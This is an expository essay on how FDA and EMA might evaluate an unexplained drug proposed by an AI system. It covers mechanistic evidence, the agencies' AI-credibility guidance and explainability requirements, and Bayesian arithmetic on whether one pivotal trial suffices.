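Choosing a dose, for example, requires such predictions. The approved dose of enoxaparin for blood clots in deep veins depends on the patient's weight, because heavier people tend to clear the drug faster. Aronson and colleagues explain that lean body weight, which leaves out fat, predicts clearance better than total weight. The difference hardly mattered in the fairly lean patients who often join trials, but in ordinary practice a dose calculated from total weight can be toxic for an obese patient. Pharmacologists can work out a better dose because they know how the body removes the drug.

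Similar knowledge helps to predict drug interactions. The CYP family of enzymes breaks down many medicines, and people inherit more or less active versions of these enzymes. Once pharmacologists know which enzyme clears a drug, they can expect the drug's level to rise in people whose version works slowly or who also take a medicine that blocks the enzyme.

Regulators also have to judge whether a result applies to patients unlike those in the trial. In 2016 a UK advisory commission considered abaloparatide, a treatment for osteoporosis in women after menopause. A trial had shown that it reduced spinal fractures. Members worried that the trial had enrolled only healthy women, although the drug was meant for older women, some of them frail. The drug's mechanism suggested that it should protect other bones too, but the commission did not accept this as sufficient evidence and wanted further research.

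FDA gave mechanistic evidence more weight when it extended the licence of ivacaftor in 2017. The drug treats cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which a faulty protein disrupts the movement of salt and water in and out of cells. Some of the mutations that cause it are too rare for a trial to be practical. FDA relied instead on laboratory tests in which the drug restored the function of cells with these mutations, and on earlier trials in patients with other mutations. FDA had to know what was wrong with the patients' cells, but it did not strictly need to know how ivacaftor corrected the fault. A drug whose action is unexplained might therefore qualify for a similar extension if the disease is well understood.

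Knowing a drug's mechanism also helps regulators anticipate harm. Most side effects arise because a drug acts on something other than its intended target. For example, some drugs block hERG, a potassium channel in the heart, and can cause dangerous heart rhythms. Laboratories now routinely test new drugs for this, and according to Aronson and colleagues, sponsors drop those that block the channel. The test works on any molecule, even if no one knows how it produces its benefit.

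Aronson and colleagues conclude with a modest proposal that someone trained in clinical pharmacology summarize a drug's proposed mechanism before the regulator's expert committee meets, and point out which parts no one has established. At a regulator such as the UK's, staff usually prepare a detailed analysis of the trials before the meeting, but mechanisms come up mainly in discussion, through the opinions of whichever experts are present. For an unexplained drug, the summary would mostly list gaps, but the committee could still approve the drug.

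### An unexplained drug with an excellent trial

Suppose an AI system proposes a pill for heart failure. In two trials with several thousand adults each, the pill cuts deaths by a third, but no laboratory can find what it acts on. The trials excluded children, people with kidney failure and people taking warfarin. The regulator has good reason to think the pill works for adults like those in the trials, but it still has to decide what to tell doctors about everyone else.

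Kidney failure is the easiest of these problems, because chemists can measure a drug in blood and urine without knowing what it does. With regular dosing, the average concentration in the blood depends on how much of the drug enters the body and how fast the body clears it:

average concentration = amount absorbed per day ÷ clearance

If the kidneys normally clear 80% of the drug and a patient has a quarter of normal kidney function, clearance falls to 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.25) = 0.4 of its usual value. The standard dose would then produce 2.5 times the usual concentration, and 40% of that dose would bring it back to normal. A small study in people with kidney disease could check this calculation, but it would not show that the usual concentration is safe for them. For instance, kidney failure can raise blood potassium, which could be dangerous if the drug acts on potassium channels in the heart.

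Laboratories can test whether the pill blocks the enzymes that clear a second drug, such as warfarin, and investigators can measure the levels of both drugs in volunteers who take them together. These studies would miss an interaction between the drugs' effects. A pill that slightly weakened clotting might cause no noticeable bleeding by itself but serious bleeding with warfarin. Pharmacologists who knew the pill's target could warn of this before anyone took the combination. Without that knowledge, the sponsor would have to test the pill with one medicine after another, and it could not test them all.

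Children raise the hardest questions. Investigators can find a dose that gives a child the same blood concentration as an adult, but the child's illness may have a different cause, and the pill may act on something a growing body needs. American law lets FDA infer that a drug works in children from trials in adults if the disease and the drug's effects are similar enough in both. FDA would have little basis for judging whether an unexplained pill's effects are similar. Aronson and colleagues give the example of antidepressants, which doctors widely prescribed to adolescents before 2005, partly because they assumed the balance of benefit and harm would be much the same as in adults. Later reviews cast doubt on both the benefit and the safety of several of these drugs, and regulators warned of an increased risk of suicidal behaviour.

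Partial knowledge thus removes much of the uncertainty about dosing and about interactions that change a drug's concentration. It removes less of the uncertainty about harm, because laboratories can test whether a molecule binds to proteins known to cause harm but cannot test every protein in the body. It does little to show whether patients will respond differently to the same concentration.

Even a known mechanism gives limited reassurance that a trial result will carry over to a new patient. Pérez-González and Rocca argue in *Evidence of biological mechanisms and health predictions* that mechanisms are better at showing that a treatment will not work in a new patient than at showing that it will. One important difference between the patient and the people in the trial is enough to cast doubt on the result, but to be confident that it carries over, a doctor would have to know that there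 are no such differences. Their example is an inhaled anaesthetic for an obese patient with diabetes, when the trials included few people like her. The anaesthetic acts on nerve cells in a way common to most animals, so it will very probably work to some extent. But body fat absorbs the gas and releases it slowly, so the doctor cannot predict from its action on nerves how long the effect will last.

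The gap between explained and unexplained drugs is therefore narrower than it seems, though it remains wide for children and for combinations of medicines. A regulator could approve the heart failure pill only for adults like those in the trials and ask for separate trials in other groups. This would be slow and expensive, and in some groups, such as pregnant women, trials may be unethical.

### Objections and replies

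Howick has argued at length that reasoning from mechanisms is unreliable. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) sets out the objections in order to answer them. Scientists' knowledge of a mechanism is usually incomplete, and what they learn in a tightly controlled laboratory may not hold outside it. Drugs sometimes have the opposite of the expected effect. Using mechanisms to extend a result to new patients is also circular, because investigators would have to study those patients to know that the mechanism works the same way in them, and by then they might no longer need the original result.

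Howick's examples include bloodletting and the advice to put babies to sleep on their fronts. Doctors gave that advice because they thought a baby lying on its back might choke on vomit. Comparative studies later showed that the advice had led to tens of thousands of avoidable deaths. In *An Introduction to Mechanisms* (2018), Parkkinen, Wallmann and Wilde reply that in many such cases people trusted a persuasive story and never examined the evidence for it. They say the same of the theory behind the rhythm drugs in the CAST trial. This is fair, but they make the point with hindsight, and the trial was needed to expose the error.

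Good evidence for a mechanism can also mislead researchers about a treatment's effect, even when the mechanism helps them decide what to test. Dalcetrapib raises HDL cholesterol, and laboratory research and population studies suggested that this would protect the heart. Aronson and colleagues report that a trial with 15,871 patients found no benefit. Researchers noticed that patients with one version of a gene had 39% fewer heart attacks and similar events on the drug, while those with another version had 27% more, which suggested a revised mechanism. But a later trial confined to patients with the favourable version found no statistically significant benefit.

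Another objection is that mechanistic evidence is sometimes redundant and that demanding it could cause needless delay. *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation* (Andreoletti and Pérez-González, 2024) attributes this objection to Andersen and Kjær's 2019 review of the EBM+ handbook. Parkkinen and colleagues already accept that clinical studies are sometimes enough. They also argue that mechanistic evidence can save time, because a regulator that considers it may not need to wait for as many trials. This is a good answer for drugs whose mechanism scientists can readily study, but not for drugs whose mechanism is unexplained. Requiring a mechanism for aspirin, for example, would have delayed it by more than 70 years.

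In *Rules versus Standards*, Andreoletti and Teira object to having regulators weigh more kinds of evidence. They contrast rules, which anyone can apply by checking a fact, with standards, which call for judgement. In their account, the FDA mostly follows a rule, which is to approve a drug that has succeeded in two randomised trials. "Approve the drug if the evidence as a whole is good enough" would be a standard, which takes more work to apply and leaves officials more open to pressure from drug companies. They cite an analysis of 379 FDA committee meetings in which members with financial ties to companies tended to favour the sponsor, apparently more so when the evidence was ambiguous.

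They argue mainly against the philosopher Nancy Cartwright, who wants regulators to judge each drug case by case. They accept that regulators could turn EBM+ into a rule by approving any drug that scores above some threshold on its checklists, though this would cost more to run than the present system. They also ask reformers to show that they can do better than the existing approach. FDA withdrew fewer than 2% of the drugs it approved between 1950 and 2011. They acknowledge that this is a rough benchmark, and it doesn't count useful drugs that FDA turned down or harmless ones that barely work.

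Howick puts the complaint about companies more bluntly, saying that an emphasis on mechanisms "plays into the hands of industry". A company that can point to a plausible mechanism might win approval on a surrogate endpoint and avoid a longer trial. Jones and colleagues reply that reviewing all the relevant studies makes it harder to pick out the favourable ones, and that companies are less likely to have paid for mechanistic studies than for trials. They also say that evidential pluralism sets a higher standard, since it requires confidence that later research will not overturn the result. Evidential pluralism cannot settle whether regulators under pressure would keep to that standard, because that depends on institutions. The complaint does not really apply to an unexplained drug, because its sponsor has no mechanism to offer as an excuse for a weak trial.

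Andreoletti and Pérez-González have tried to test this view with data on the FDA's accelerated approvals, which they argue amount to evidential pluralism in practice because evidence about mechanisms makes up for limited trials. Since 1992 the FDA has offered accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases, based on their effect on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. By the end of 2021 the FDA had granted 278 accelerated approvals and withdrawn 32 of the drugs, or about 11%, compared with 2.8% of 320 drugs approved between 1980 and 1992. They call the comparison only suggestive. Drugs with accelerated approval usually leave the market because a later trial finds no benefit, whereas other drugs usually leave because they prove unsafe. The figures also concern drugs with a plausible mechanism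 and limited trials, so they are better evidence against using mechanisms in place of trials than against asking for both.

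## The view that the AI system itself must be examined

The FDA and EMA take a position between the two views above. They do not require anyone to understand how a drug works, but they do not accept every result a company reports. If an AI model produced some of the evidence about a medicine, both agencies want the company to show that the model is reliable enough for that task, and they ask for more proof when a mistake would do more harm.

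### FDA's seven steps

FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) describes seven steps for establishing the credibility of AI models that produce evidence for regulators. FDA defines credibility as trust, established by evidence, in a model's performance for one context of use, meaning its specific role and scope in answering one question. FDA therefore does not propose to certify a model for all uses. A model that reads scans well enough to help recruit patients might not be good enough to judge whether their tumours shrank.

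The guidance does not cover drug discovery. FDA states this in the section on scope and again in a footnote, which excludes discovery from the agency's definition of a drug's life cycle. The guidance also does not cover office work, such as drafting an application, that does not affect patients' safety, the drug's quality or the reliability of a study.

FDA illustrates the first three steps with an imaginary treatment, Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some people were at low risk, so the sponsor of a new trial wants to use an AI model to identify them and send them home. Step 1 is to state the question, in this case which participants are at low enough risk to go without hospital monitoring. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's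 risk from laboratory values and other characteristics recorded before treatment, and its prediction alone will determine who stays.

In step 3, the sponsor uses two factors to rate the risk of relying on the model. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how serious the harm from a wrong answer would be, and FDA recommends that sponsors also consider how likely that harm is. For Drug A, the overall risk is high because both factors are high. The model's output alone determines who goes home, and someone sent home by mistake could have the reaction where nobody can treat it properly.

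FDA's other example is a camera system that checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence of a mistake is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from every batch, which makes the model's influence low and the overall risk medium. The sponsor of Drug A could similarly reduce its model's influence, for instance by sending people home only if a blood test some hours after the dose was also normal.

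Neither factor depends on whether anyone understands the model. The risk FDA rates is the risk of a wrong and harmful decision, "not risk intrinsic to the model". A scorecard that a nurse could add up by hand and a neural network with a billion parameters would get the same rating if they were used for the same job. FDA based this part of the framework on an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. Engineers can read the equations in those models, so they have a reason to trust them besides their performance in tests. The case for trusting a neural network rests much more on the tests.

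Step 4 is to plan those tests and their documentation. For a high-risk model, FDA may ask for the model's inputs, outputs, architecture and parameters, the data used to develop it, and how the developers trained it. The sponsor should measure its performance on data not used in its development, perhaps from a different trial or health system. If a person will work with the model, the sponsor should test how well the two perform together. All performance estimates should have confidence intervals.

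Confidence intervals matter a great deal when the harm is rare. Suppose the sponsor tests its model on the records of 1,000 earlier participants, 20 of whom had the reaction, and the model rates 19 of those 20 as high risk. That is 95% of cases, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to almost 100%, so the model might miss a quarter of the people who would have the reaction. A reviewer could see this problem without knowing how the model tells one participant from another.

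The sponsor carries out the plan in step 5 and writes up the results in step 6, including any departures from the plan. Step 7 is to decide whether the model is adequate for its context of use. If it isn't, the sponsor can test it more rigorously, develop it with more data, add controls to limit the harm or try another kind of model. The sponsor can also bring in other evidence, so that less depends on the model, or change or abandon the proposed use. A sponsor that cannot make its model credible may therefore still be able to answer the question with other evidence.

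### Disclosure of methods instead of reasons

FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how AI models reach their conclusions. It asks sponsors for "methodological transparency", meaning a description of how they developed the model, rather than for reasons that a person can read and check. The sponsor of Drug A would disclose the model's architecture, training data and error rates, but in the draft FDA does not ask it to explain why the model sent a particular participant home.

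In *FDA's action plan for AI in drug development*, a guide for scientists, Henderson interprets the agency's documents to mean that it expects more explainability when the stakes are higher. FDA reviewers may well behave that way, but the 2025 draft asks sponsors for information about the model and its performance and does not ask them to explain individual outputs.

An advantage of disclosure is that other people can check it. A reviewer can find out whether the test data were separate from the training data, whereas a persuasive explanation might be false. But an overall error rate shows only how often a model fails, not under what conditions. If the Drug A model depended on a quirk of one hospital's laboratory equipment, it could do well on more data from that hospital and badly elsewhere. Independent test data would reveal the problem only if they came from a hospital without the quirk.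 Someone who knew what the model relied on could anticipate the problem. FDA's main remedy for models that remain in use is to have sponsors monitor their performance and retest them when necessary.

The guidance is not binding, and it was apparently still a draft in December 2026. The comment period closed in April 2025. FDA still called it a draft on its drug centre's website in mid-2026, and there is no sign that the agency has issued a final version since. In July 2026, Bilodeau reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer had left. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, whom the 2025 draft names as the drug centre's contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who now led AI work across the agency.

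FDA also replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on 16 November 2026. FDA (2026) attributes the change to Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use the new term in documents other than statutes. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the government's medical research agency, gives the new term the same statutory definition that FDA's 2025 draft gives for AI. The new name therefore does not imply that a system is more intelligent than a person, and there is no reason to think it changes what FDA expects of sponsors.

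### EMA's terms for black-box models

EMA's *Reflection paper on the use of AI in the medicinal product lifecycle* (2024) covers everything from drug discovery to monitoring after approval. EMA uses the term "high patient risk" when an AI system affects patients' safety, and "high regulatory impact" when it substantially affects a regulator's decision. A system can have one without the other. A model that sets doses in a small early trial could hurt someone but have little influence on whether the drug is approved. If a model only scores scans after a large trial has ended, it cannot hurt the participants, but it could lead EMA to recommend a useless drug.

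EMA prefers interpretable models, which it defines as those whose exact behaviour a person can trace and understand. An example would be a scorecard that adds points for age, kidney function and blood pressure. EMA gives fairness, accountability and preventing bias as its reasons, but accepts that several of the best-performing kinds of model give people only limited insight into how they work.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) allows a developer to use a black-box model, but the developer has to show that interpretable models do not perform well enough or are not robust. The agency also expects a general rationale for using the model, details of its architecture and development, its test results, and a plan for monitoring it and managing the risks of its opacity. It recommends that developers discuss such models with it in detail through its procedures for scientific advice or for qualifying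 new methods.

If a simple scorecard identified 18 of the 20 Drug A participants who had the reaction and a neural network identified 19, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the sponsor would have trouble persuading EMA that it needed the network. FDA's draft contains no such comparison. It asks the sponsor for a rationale for its modelling approach, but does not put opaque models at a disadvantage.

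London's argument about accuracy counts against EMA's preference if the network is clearly better. Among 1,000 people who would have the reaction, a scorecard that caught 90% would send 100 home, while a network that caught 95% would send 50 home. EMA does not say how much worse the interpretable model must be to count as "unsatisfactory". If its assessors applied the word to any scorecard that fell short of what the task required, the preference would do little harm. But if they accepted any scorecard that seemed adequate by itself, the clearer model would send home 50 people whom the network would have caught.

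EMA also wants developers of black-box models to use explanation techniques whenever possible, both for the model as a whole and for individual outputs. It names two, SHAP and LIME. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and assigns each input a share of the difference between that average and the prediction for one person:

prediction = average prediction + contribution of input 1 + contribution of input 2 + …

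If the average predicted risk for Drug A is 2% and one participant's is 9%, SHAP might assign 5 percentage points to a liver enzyme, 3 to age and minus 1 to body weight. LIME makes small changes to the participant's data, records how the prediction changes, and fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for similar cases. For models that read images, EMA recommends maps of the areas that influenced the output, so that a reviewer can check whether the model relied on the relevant part. These are all post hoc explanations, and they may or may not be faithful to the model. Even a faithful explanation would describe the model rather than the patient. The liver enzyme could raise the predicted risk without helping to cause the reaction.

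If a company uses a high-risk or high-impact model in a clinical trial, and EMA has not already qualified it for that use, the agency may also ask for the model's full architecture, its development logs, its training data and a description of how the company processed the data. If an outside supplier made the model, EMA expects the supplier to have provided these details through the qualification procedure. A small company that pays to use a commercial model may find this hard to arrange.

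EMA also has strict rules on testing. A developer who revises a model after disappointing test results must use a new test set, because reusing the old one would let information about the answers leak into the model. Leaks also happen by accident, for example when the same patient appears in two databases. EMA therefore wants developers to test high-stakes models on newly collected data, particularly non-transparent models meant for late-stage trials. It has further rules for models in pivotal trials and for models that choose patients' treatments.

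Unlike FDA's draft, the reflection paper addresses discovery. EMA says AI in discovery can have low regulatory impact if poor performance affects only the developer. If the results become part of the evidence for the drug, the developer should follow the principles for laboratory and animal studies. These can include testing the model prospectively and specifying the analyses in advance when its output bears on patients' safety or the balance of benefit and risk. The developer should also check its models and data for bias against people with less common genetic variants.

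### The joint principles and the manufacturing annex

In January 2026 the two agencies published ten principles for using AI in drug development. According to Henderson, they are not binding and largely repeat the spirit of principles for medical devices that FDA agreed with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021. Under the principles, developers should define a clear context of use, match the assessment of a model's performance to the risk the model poses, document their data, and keep monitoring a model after they start using it. The principle on model design lists interpretability, explainability and predictive performance as things to consider, but gives no rule for when the first two conflict with performance. EMA can therefore keep its preference for interpretable models, and FDA can continue without such a preference.

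In July 2025 the European Commission opened a consultation on more specific rules for factories, in a draft Annex 22, on AI, to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. For tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft would in effect allow only locked algorithms, excluding models that keep learning during use and those that can give different outputs for the same input. Under the draft, manufacturers should not use generative AI or large language models for these tasks. The consultation closed in October 2025, and it is unclear whether the Commission has since adopted a final version. In February, Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA's CDER agenda includes new guidance on digital health technologies* that the US FDA's drug centre was planning guidance on AI in manufacturing.

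The draft annex is also stricter about explanations than the FDA guidance. A manufacturer testing a model for a critical task would have to record which features of the data led to each decision and review whether they were appropriate. The camera system for vials could probably meet this requirement, since it should be responding to the liquid level and not to a scratch on the glass. When a model's confidence in a result is low, the model would have to mark the case as undecided. These rules would apply equally to a factory making aspirin and one making an unexplained molecule from an AI system, because the annex covers how companies make a drug, not how they chose it.

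| | FDA | EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Draft guidance, January 2025 | Reflection paper, September 2024 |
| How it judges the stakes | Model influence combined with decision consequence | High patient risk and high regulatory impact |
| Opaque models | No preference against them, but sponsors disclose their methods and test results | Acceptable if interpretable models are unsatisfactory |
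| Explanation techniques | No specific request | SHAP, LIME or image maps whenever possible |
| Drug discovery | Outside the guidance | Low impact if errors affect only the developer; stricter if the results become evidence |

### Whether people are owed reasons

Both agencies judge a model mainly by its performance. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that performance is not enough when AI systems exercise power over people. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that the people subject to a power widely believe its holders are using it rightfully. People form that belief partly from reasons they can understand. Abiri cites Tom Tyler's research, which found that people are more willing to accept decisions, even unfavorable ones, when an authority explains itself intelligibly. If nobody can explain why a system acted, its decisions will seem arbitrary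 even when they are correct. On this view, opacity is a defect however accurate the system is.

Abiri does not demand an explanation of every output. Where one is impossible, an institution could publish stable principles describing what its system is meant to do and what it will not do. It could also send people a short letter with reasons when a decision seriously affects them, and give them a predictable way to challenge it. These measures would go beyond FDA's draft, in which the sponsor discloses its methods to the agency but not to the people the model affects. A participant in the Drug A trial could reasonably want to know that an AI model alone would determine whether they stayed in hospital, and how to ask for a second opinion.

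Abiri is concerned with AI power in general, including in search engines, social media and government agencies, and the argument is somewhat weaker for a fixed drug. The FDA and EMA, not the AI system, control whether patients can get the drug, and they can give reasons for a decision even if they can't explain why the drug works. The FDA could say that it approved a heart failure pill because fewer people died on it than on a placebo in two well-run trials. Both agencies publish their assessments of new drugs, so others can check and dispute these reasons.

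The argument would apply much more directly if regulators started using opaque models to make their own decisions. Bilodeau describes Elsa, a large language model that FDA has introduced across the agency for support tasks such as writing and summarising reports. In December 2025, FDA also announced plans to use AI agents to help review products before they go on sale. As long as staff still make the decisions, they can be asked to justify them. But if FDA rejected a drug because a model had scored it poorly and nobody could explain the score, the company and the patients who wanted the drug would have the complaint that Abiri describes.

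Those who think outcomes are enough can reply that a person with heart failure gains more from a pill that prevents deaths than from a satisfying explanation of where it came from. If regulators withheld approval until someone could supply that explanation, people would die, and many of those at risk would not have chosen to wait. Patients can also refuse a drug they do not trust, whereas someone denied benefits by an agency's software cannot opt out of the decision.

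Abiri's definition supports this reply in one respect. If legitimacy depends on what people actually accept, then the public's long acceptance of paracetamol and lithium suggests that approving an unexplained drug can be legitimate. But public acceptance also affects results. Abiri points out that voluntary cooperation depends on people recognising an authority as rightful, and a vaccine that people refuse to take protects nobody. Patients might be more suspicious of a drug that an AI system designed for unknown reasons than of an old drug their parents took, and surveys could help to find out. Strong suspicion would be a reason for regulators to explain the trial evidence well, rather than to withhold a drug that works.

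### A molecule that none of these rules reach

Suppose that no AI model chose the patients, set the dose or analysed the results in the two large trials where the unexplained heart failure pill did well. The company applies for approval without saying why the system proposed this molecule, because nobody knows.

FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery, so it does not cover this use of AI. Removing the exclusion would make little difference. The regulator must decide whether the drug prevents deaths, and can do so from the trials without any evidence from the model. In FDA's terms, the model has no influence on that decision, so the company has no context of use to defend. It would not have to disclose the system's architecture or training data, let alone explain why the system chose the drug.

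EMA's rules lead to much the same result. If the system performs poorly, the company wastes money on molecules that fail, and EMA treats that as a low regulatory impact. EMA's preference for interpretable models and its advice to use SHAP or LIME are general, but it scales its scrutiny to the risk, so it would have little reason to apply them here. The middle position therefore imposes almost no extra demands in the case where an AI system's reasons are most obscure.

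When a discovery system performs badly, volunteers in early trials bear some of the risk along with the developer, because they take the molecules it proposes. A system might also learn mainly from the cells of people with European ancestry and propose a drug that works less well in other people. A trial that enrolled a similar group would not reveal this. Examining the system's training data could alert the regulator to the possibility, even if nobody could explain why the system chose the molecule.

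If the company offers the system's output as evidence, however, it would have to show that the output is credible. For example, it might use an AI prediction that the molecule will not damage the liver to justify doing fewer animal studies. FDA's guidance covers using AI to reduce the number of such studies, and EMA would also regard the prediction as part of the evidence.

Testing a toxicity predictor could be harder if the company also used it to design the molecule. Suppose the predictor wrongly clears only 1% of toxic molecules in an ordinary test. If a design system generates 100,000 toxic molecules and discards those the predictor flags, about 1,000 will remain. If the design system also learns from the predictor's scores, it may drift towards the kinds of molecule that the predictor gets wrong, and the error rate could rise well above 1%. A reviewer could raise this under FDA's fourth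 step, which requires the sponsor to explain how its test data apply to the context of use. A convincing test would have to include molecules that the design system produced.

These rules may also discourage companies from sharing what they know. The AI system might produce a plausible account of how the heart failure drug acts, which might help doctors anticipate dangerous combinations with other medicines. A company would have to establish the system's credibility only if it submitted this account in support of its application, so a company with good trial results would have little reason to submit it. It is reasonable to ask for evidence before relying on the account, because it might be wrong. But a regulator could reduce the problem by letting companies submit such accounts as leads for laboratory testing, without counting them as evidence for approval.

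Henderson advises companies not to assume that FDA will exclude discovery indefinitely, since EMA already covers some of it and the two agencies seem to be converging. If FDA adopted EMA's approach, companies that rely on a discovery model's predictions in their applications would face more questions. Companies relying only on ordinary trials would see little change, because EMA also reserves its stricter expectations for results that become part of the evidence.

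## How much more trial evidence an unexplained treatment needs

The FDA does not require a sponsor to know how its drug works, but a sponsor that does know can often win approval with fewer or smaller trials. An unexplained treatment does not qualify for most of these reductions. How much more trial evidence it needs as a result depends largely on how likely it was to work before its main trial began.

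### One trial plus confirmatory evidence

For decades FDA generally expected two successful trials of a new drug, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced that one trial would be the default. Makary was then FDA's commissioner and Prasad ran its biologics center. They put the cost of a pivotal trial, the main trial behind an approval, at $30 million to $150 million. They argued that two trials made sense when developers tested substances with little reason to expect any effect. Scientists now, in their view, usually work out a drug's precise mechanism and can watch it change the body's chemistry. The older case for two trials still partly applies to a molecule whose mechanism is unexplained. Prasad and Makary allowed for this by saying FDA may ask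 for more trials of a product with a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action".

The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs was a smaller change than it sounded, since more than half of the 49 new medicines of 2020 reached the market on one pivotal trial, according to the trade publication BioPharma Dive. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former commissioner Robert Califf made a similar point and added that many single trials in heart disease were large enough to meet the statistical standard of two. Others objected to the way officials made the change. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complained that they had published a two-page opinion piece with no draft guidance to explain it.

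In June 2026, FDA issued revised draft guidance on demonstrating substantial evidence of effectiveness, with comments due by 22 September. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The draft leaves the legal standard unchanged.

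Under the draft, a sponsor with one trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence or a highly persuasive trial. FDA expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other controlled trials, either of the same drug in a closely related disease or of approved drugs in the same class. In both cases it considers how similar the mechanisms are. For example, the sponsor of zasocitinib could in principle cite trials of deucravacitinib, a psoriasis drug approved in 2022 that blocks the same enzyme, subject to the rules on using another company's data. If a drug has no known target, its sponsor has no such related drug to cite.

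The other route is more promising for an unexplained drug. A highly persuasive trial would enrol a broad range of patients at many sites and measure an outcome such as death or irreversible harm. Its results should be convincing statistically and medically, and should largely hold up across different outcomes and groups of patients. If a trial is good enough, the early studies that justified starting it may provide sufficient confirmation. The imaginary heart failure pill that cut deaths by a third could qualify, and FDA notes that a second trial after such a result might be unethical.

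FDA also says it may accept mechanistic evidence as confirmation when circumstances call for flexibility, such as a severe or rare disease with no good treatment. Scientists must understand the disease well and the drug's mechanism clearly, and they must show that the drug acts directly on the main cause of the disease. FDA's example is a drug that corrects a defect in a single gene or enzyme. An unexplained drug cannot meet these conditions, but its sponsor could still use natural history data, which are records of how the disease progresses without treatment, as confirmation. If a trial showed that a drug greatly prolonged life, a separate registry could confirm that patients in the control group had died about as early as untreated patients usually do.

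### What a positive trial is worth

FDA's warning about poorly understood drugs rests on a simple calculation. A trial can succeed because the drug works or because of luck, and luck is the likelier explanation if few drugs of that kind work. The chance that a positive result is true is

power × prior ÷ (power × prior + α × (1 − prior))

The prior is the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Power is the chance that a working drug passes the trial, and is often about 0.9. The chance that a useless drug passes is α. Trials commonly set α at 0.025, counting only errors in the drug's favour, so one useless drug in 40 passes.

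If half of 100 drugs work, 45 of those 50 pass their trials, along with one or two of the useless ones, so about 97% of the positive results are true. If only ten of the 100 work, nine of them pass, along with two or three of the 90 useless drugs. Equally good trials then produce positive results of which only 80% are true.

A stricter α can make up the difference. To get back to 97% with a prior of 10%, the trial would need an α of about 0.0028, or one false pass in 360. A stricter test needs more patients if it is to keep the same power. The number of patients is roughly proportional to

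(z_α + z_power)²

where each z is the number of standard errors that corresponds to the chosen probability. For the usual trial this is (1.96 + 1.28)², or about 10.5. With the stricter α it is (2.77 + 1.28)², or about 16.4. A trial that would have needed 1,000 patients now needs about 1,560. The table gives the same calculation for other priors.

| Prior | Chance that one positive trial is right | α needed for 97% | Patients needed, if the usual trial has 1,000 | Chance that two positive trials are right |
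|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 0.025 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 30% | 94% | 0.011 | 1,220 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 80% | 0.0028 | 1,560 | 99% |
| 1% | 27% | 0.00025 | 2,160 | 93% |

Two trials at the usual level do even better than one stricter trial when the prior is 10%, because a useless drug would have to pass both by chance. Prasad and Makary calculate that requiring two trials cuts false positives from 250 to 6 per 10,000 useless drugs. But two trials of 1,000 patients each need more people than one trial of 1,560, and a drug that works has only an 81% chance of passing both.

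These figures describe positive trials as a group, and a trial that barely passes is much weaker evidence than the average success. A result exactly at the significance threshold is only about three times as likely if the drug has the effect its sponsor planned for as it is if the drug does nothing. That would raise a prior of 10% to 25%. A result far beyond the threshold can overcome even a very low prior, so a regulator should look at how strong the result is as well as whether it passed.

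Nobody has measured how much a missing mechanism lowers the prior, but the pass rates of ordinary drugs give a starting point. The share of drugs that pass is power × prior + α × (1 − prior). If 25% to 30% of drugs pass phase 3, as in the FDA's typical figures, the average prior at that stage is about 26% to 31%. Industry surveys usually find that more than half pass, which would put the average prior above 50%. The prior for ordinary drugs is therefore uncertain too, and most of those drugs had a mechanism their sponsors believed in.

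Early trials can also raise a low prior. Suppose an unexplained molecule has a 5% chance of working when it enters phase 2, and the phase 2 trial has 80% power and passes 10% of useless drugs. Success would raise the chance to about 30%. A good phase 2 trial can therefore partly make up for a missing explanation, provided it measures something that matters to patients.

The calculation accounts only for errors due to chance. If side effects reveal who is taking the drug, for instance, a second trial with the same flaw may be biased in the same way. FDA therefore considers that two trials with different designs can be more persuasive than two identical ones. This matters more for an unexplained drug, because researchers have no laboratory explanation of how it works that could make them doubt a misleading result.

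### EMA's approach to a single trial

EMA's scientific committee took a similar position in a 2001 paper on applications with one pivotal study. The committee generally required at least one controlled trial with statistically compelling and clinically relevant results. Its reasons for running more than one included the lack of a pharmacological rationale and a field in which later studies had failed to confirm apparently convincing results. A sponsor relying on a single trial would need exceptionally compelling results, normally with much stronger statistical significance than usual.

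The committee also told assessors to consider whether the hypothesis was plausible. For an unexplained drug, this requires more judgement than the arithmetic does. An assessor could reasonably treat a missing mechanism as a low prior probability that the drug works and ask for a stronger result, but could also treat it as a separate defect that no single trial would fix. EMA did not set a numerical threshold for deciding this. Pitts asked whether other countries would change their standards after FDA's announcement, but FDA and EMA already had similar approaches to this question. A company that wants to sell an unexplained drug in both markets would be wise to plan for two trials, or for one large trial that measures deaths or serious illness.

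### When a known cause replaces a large trial

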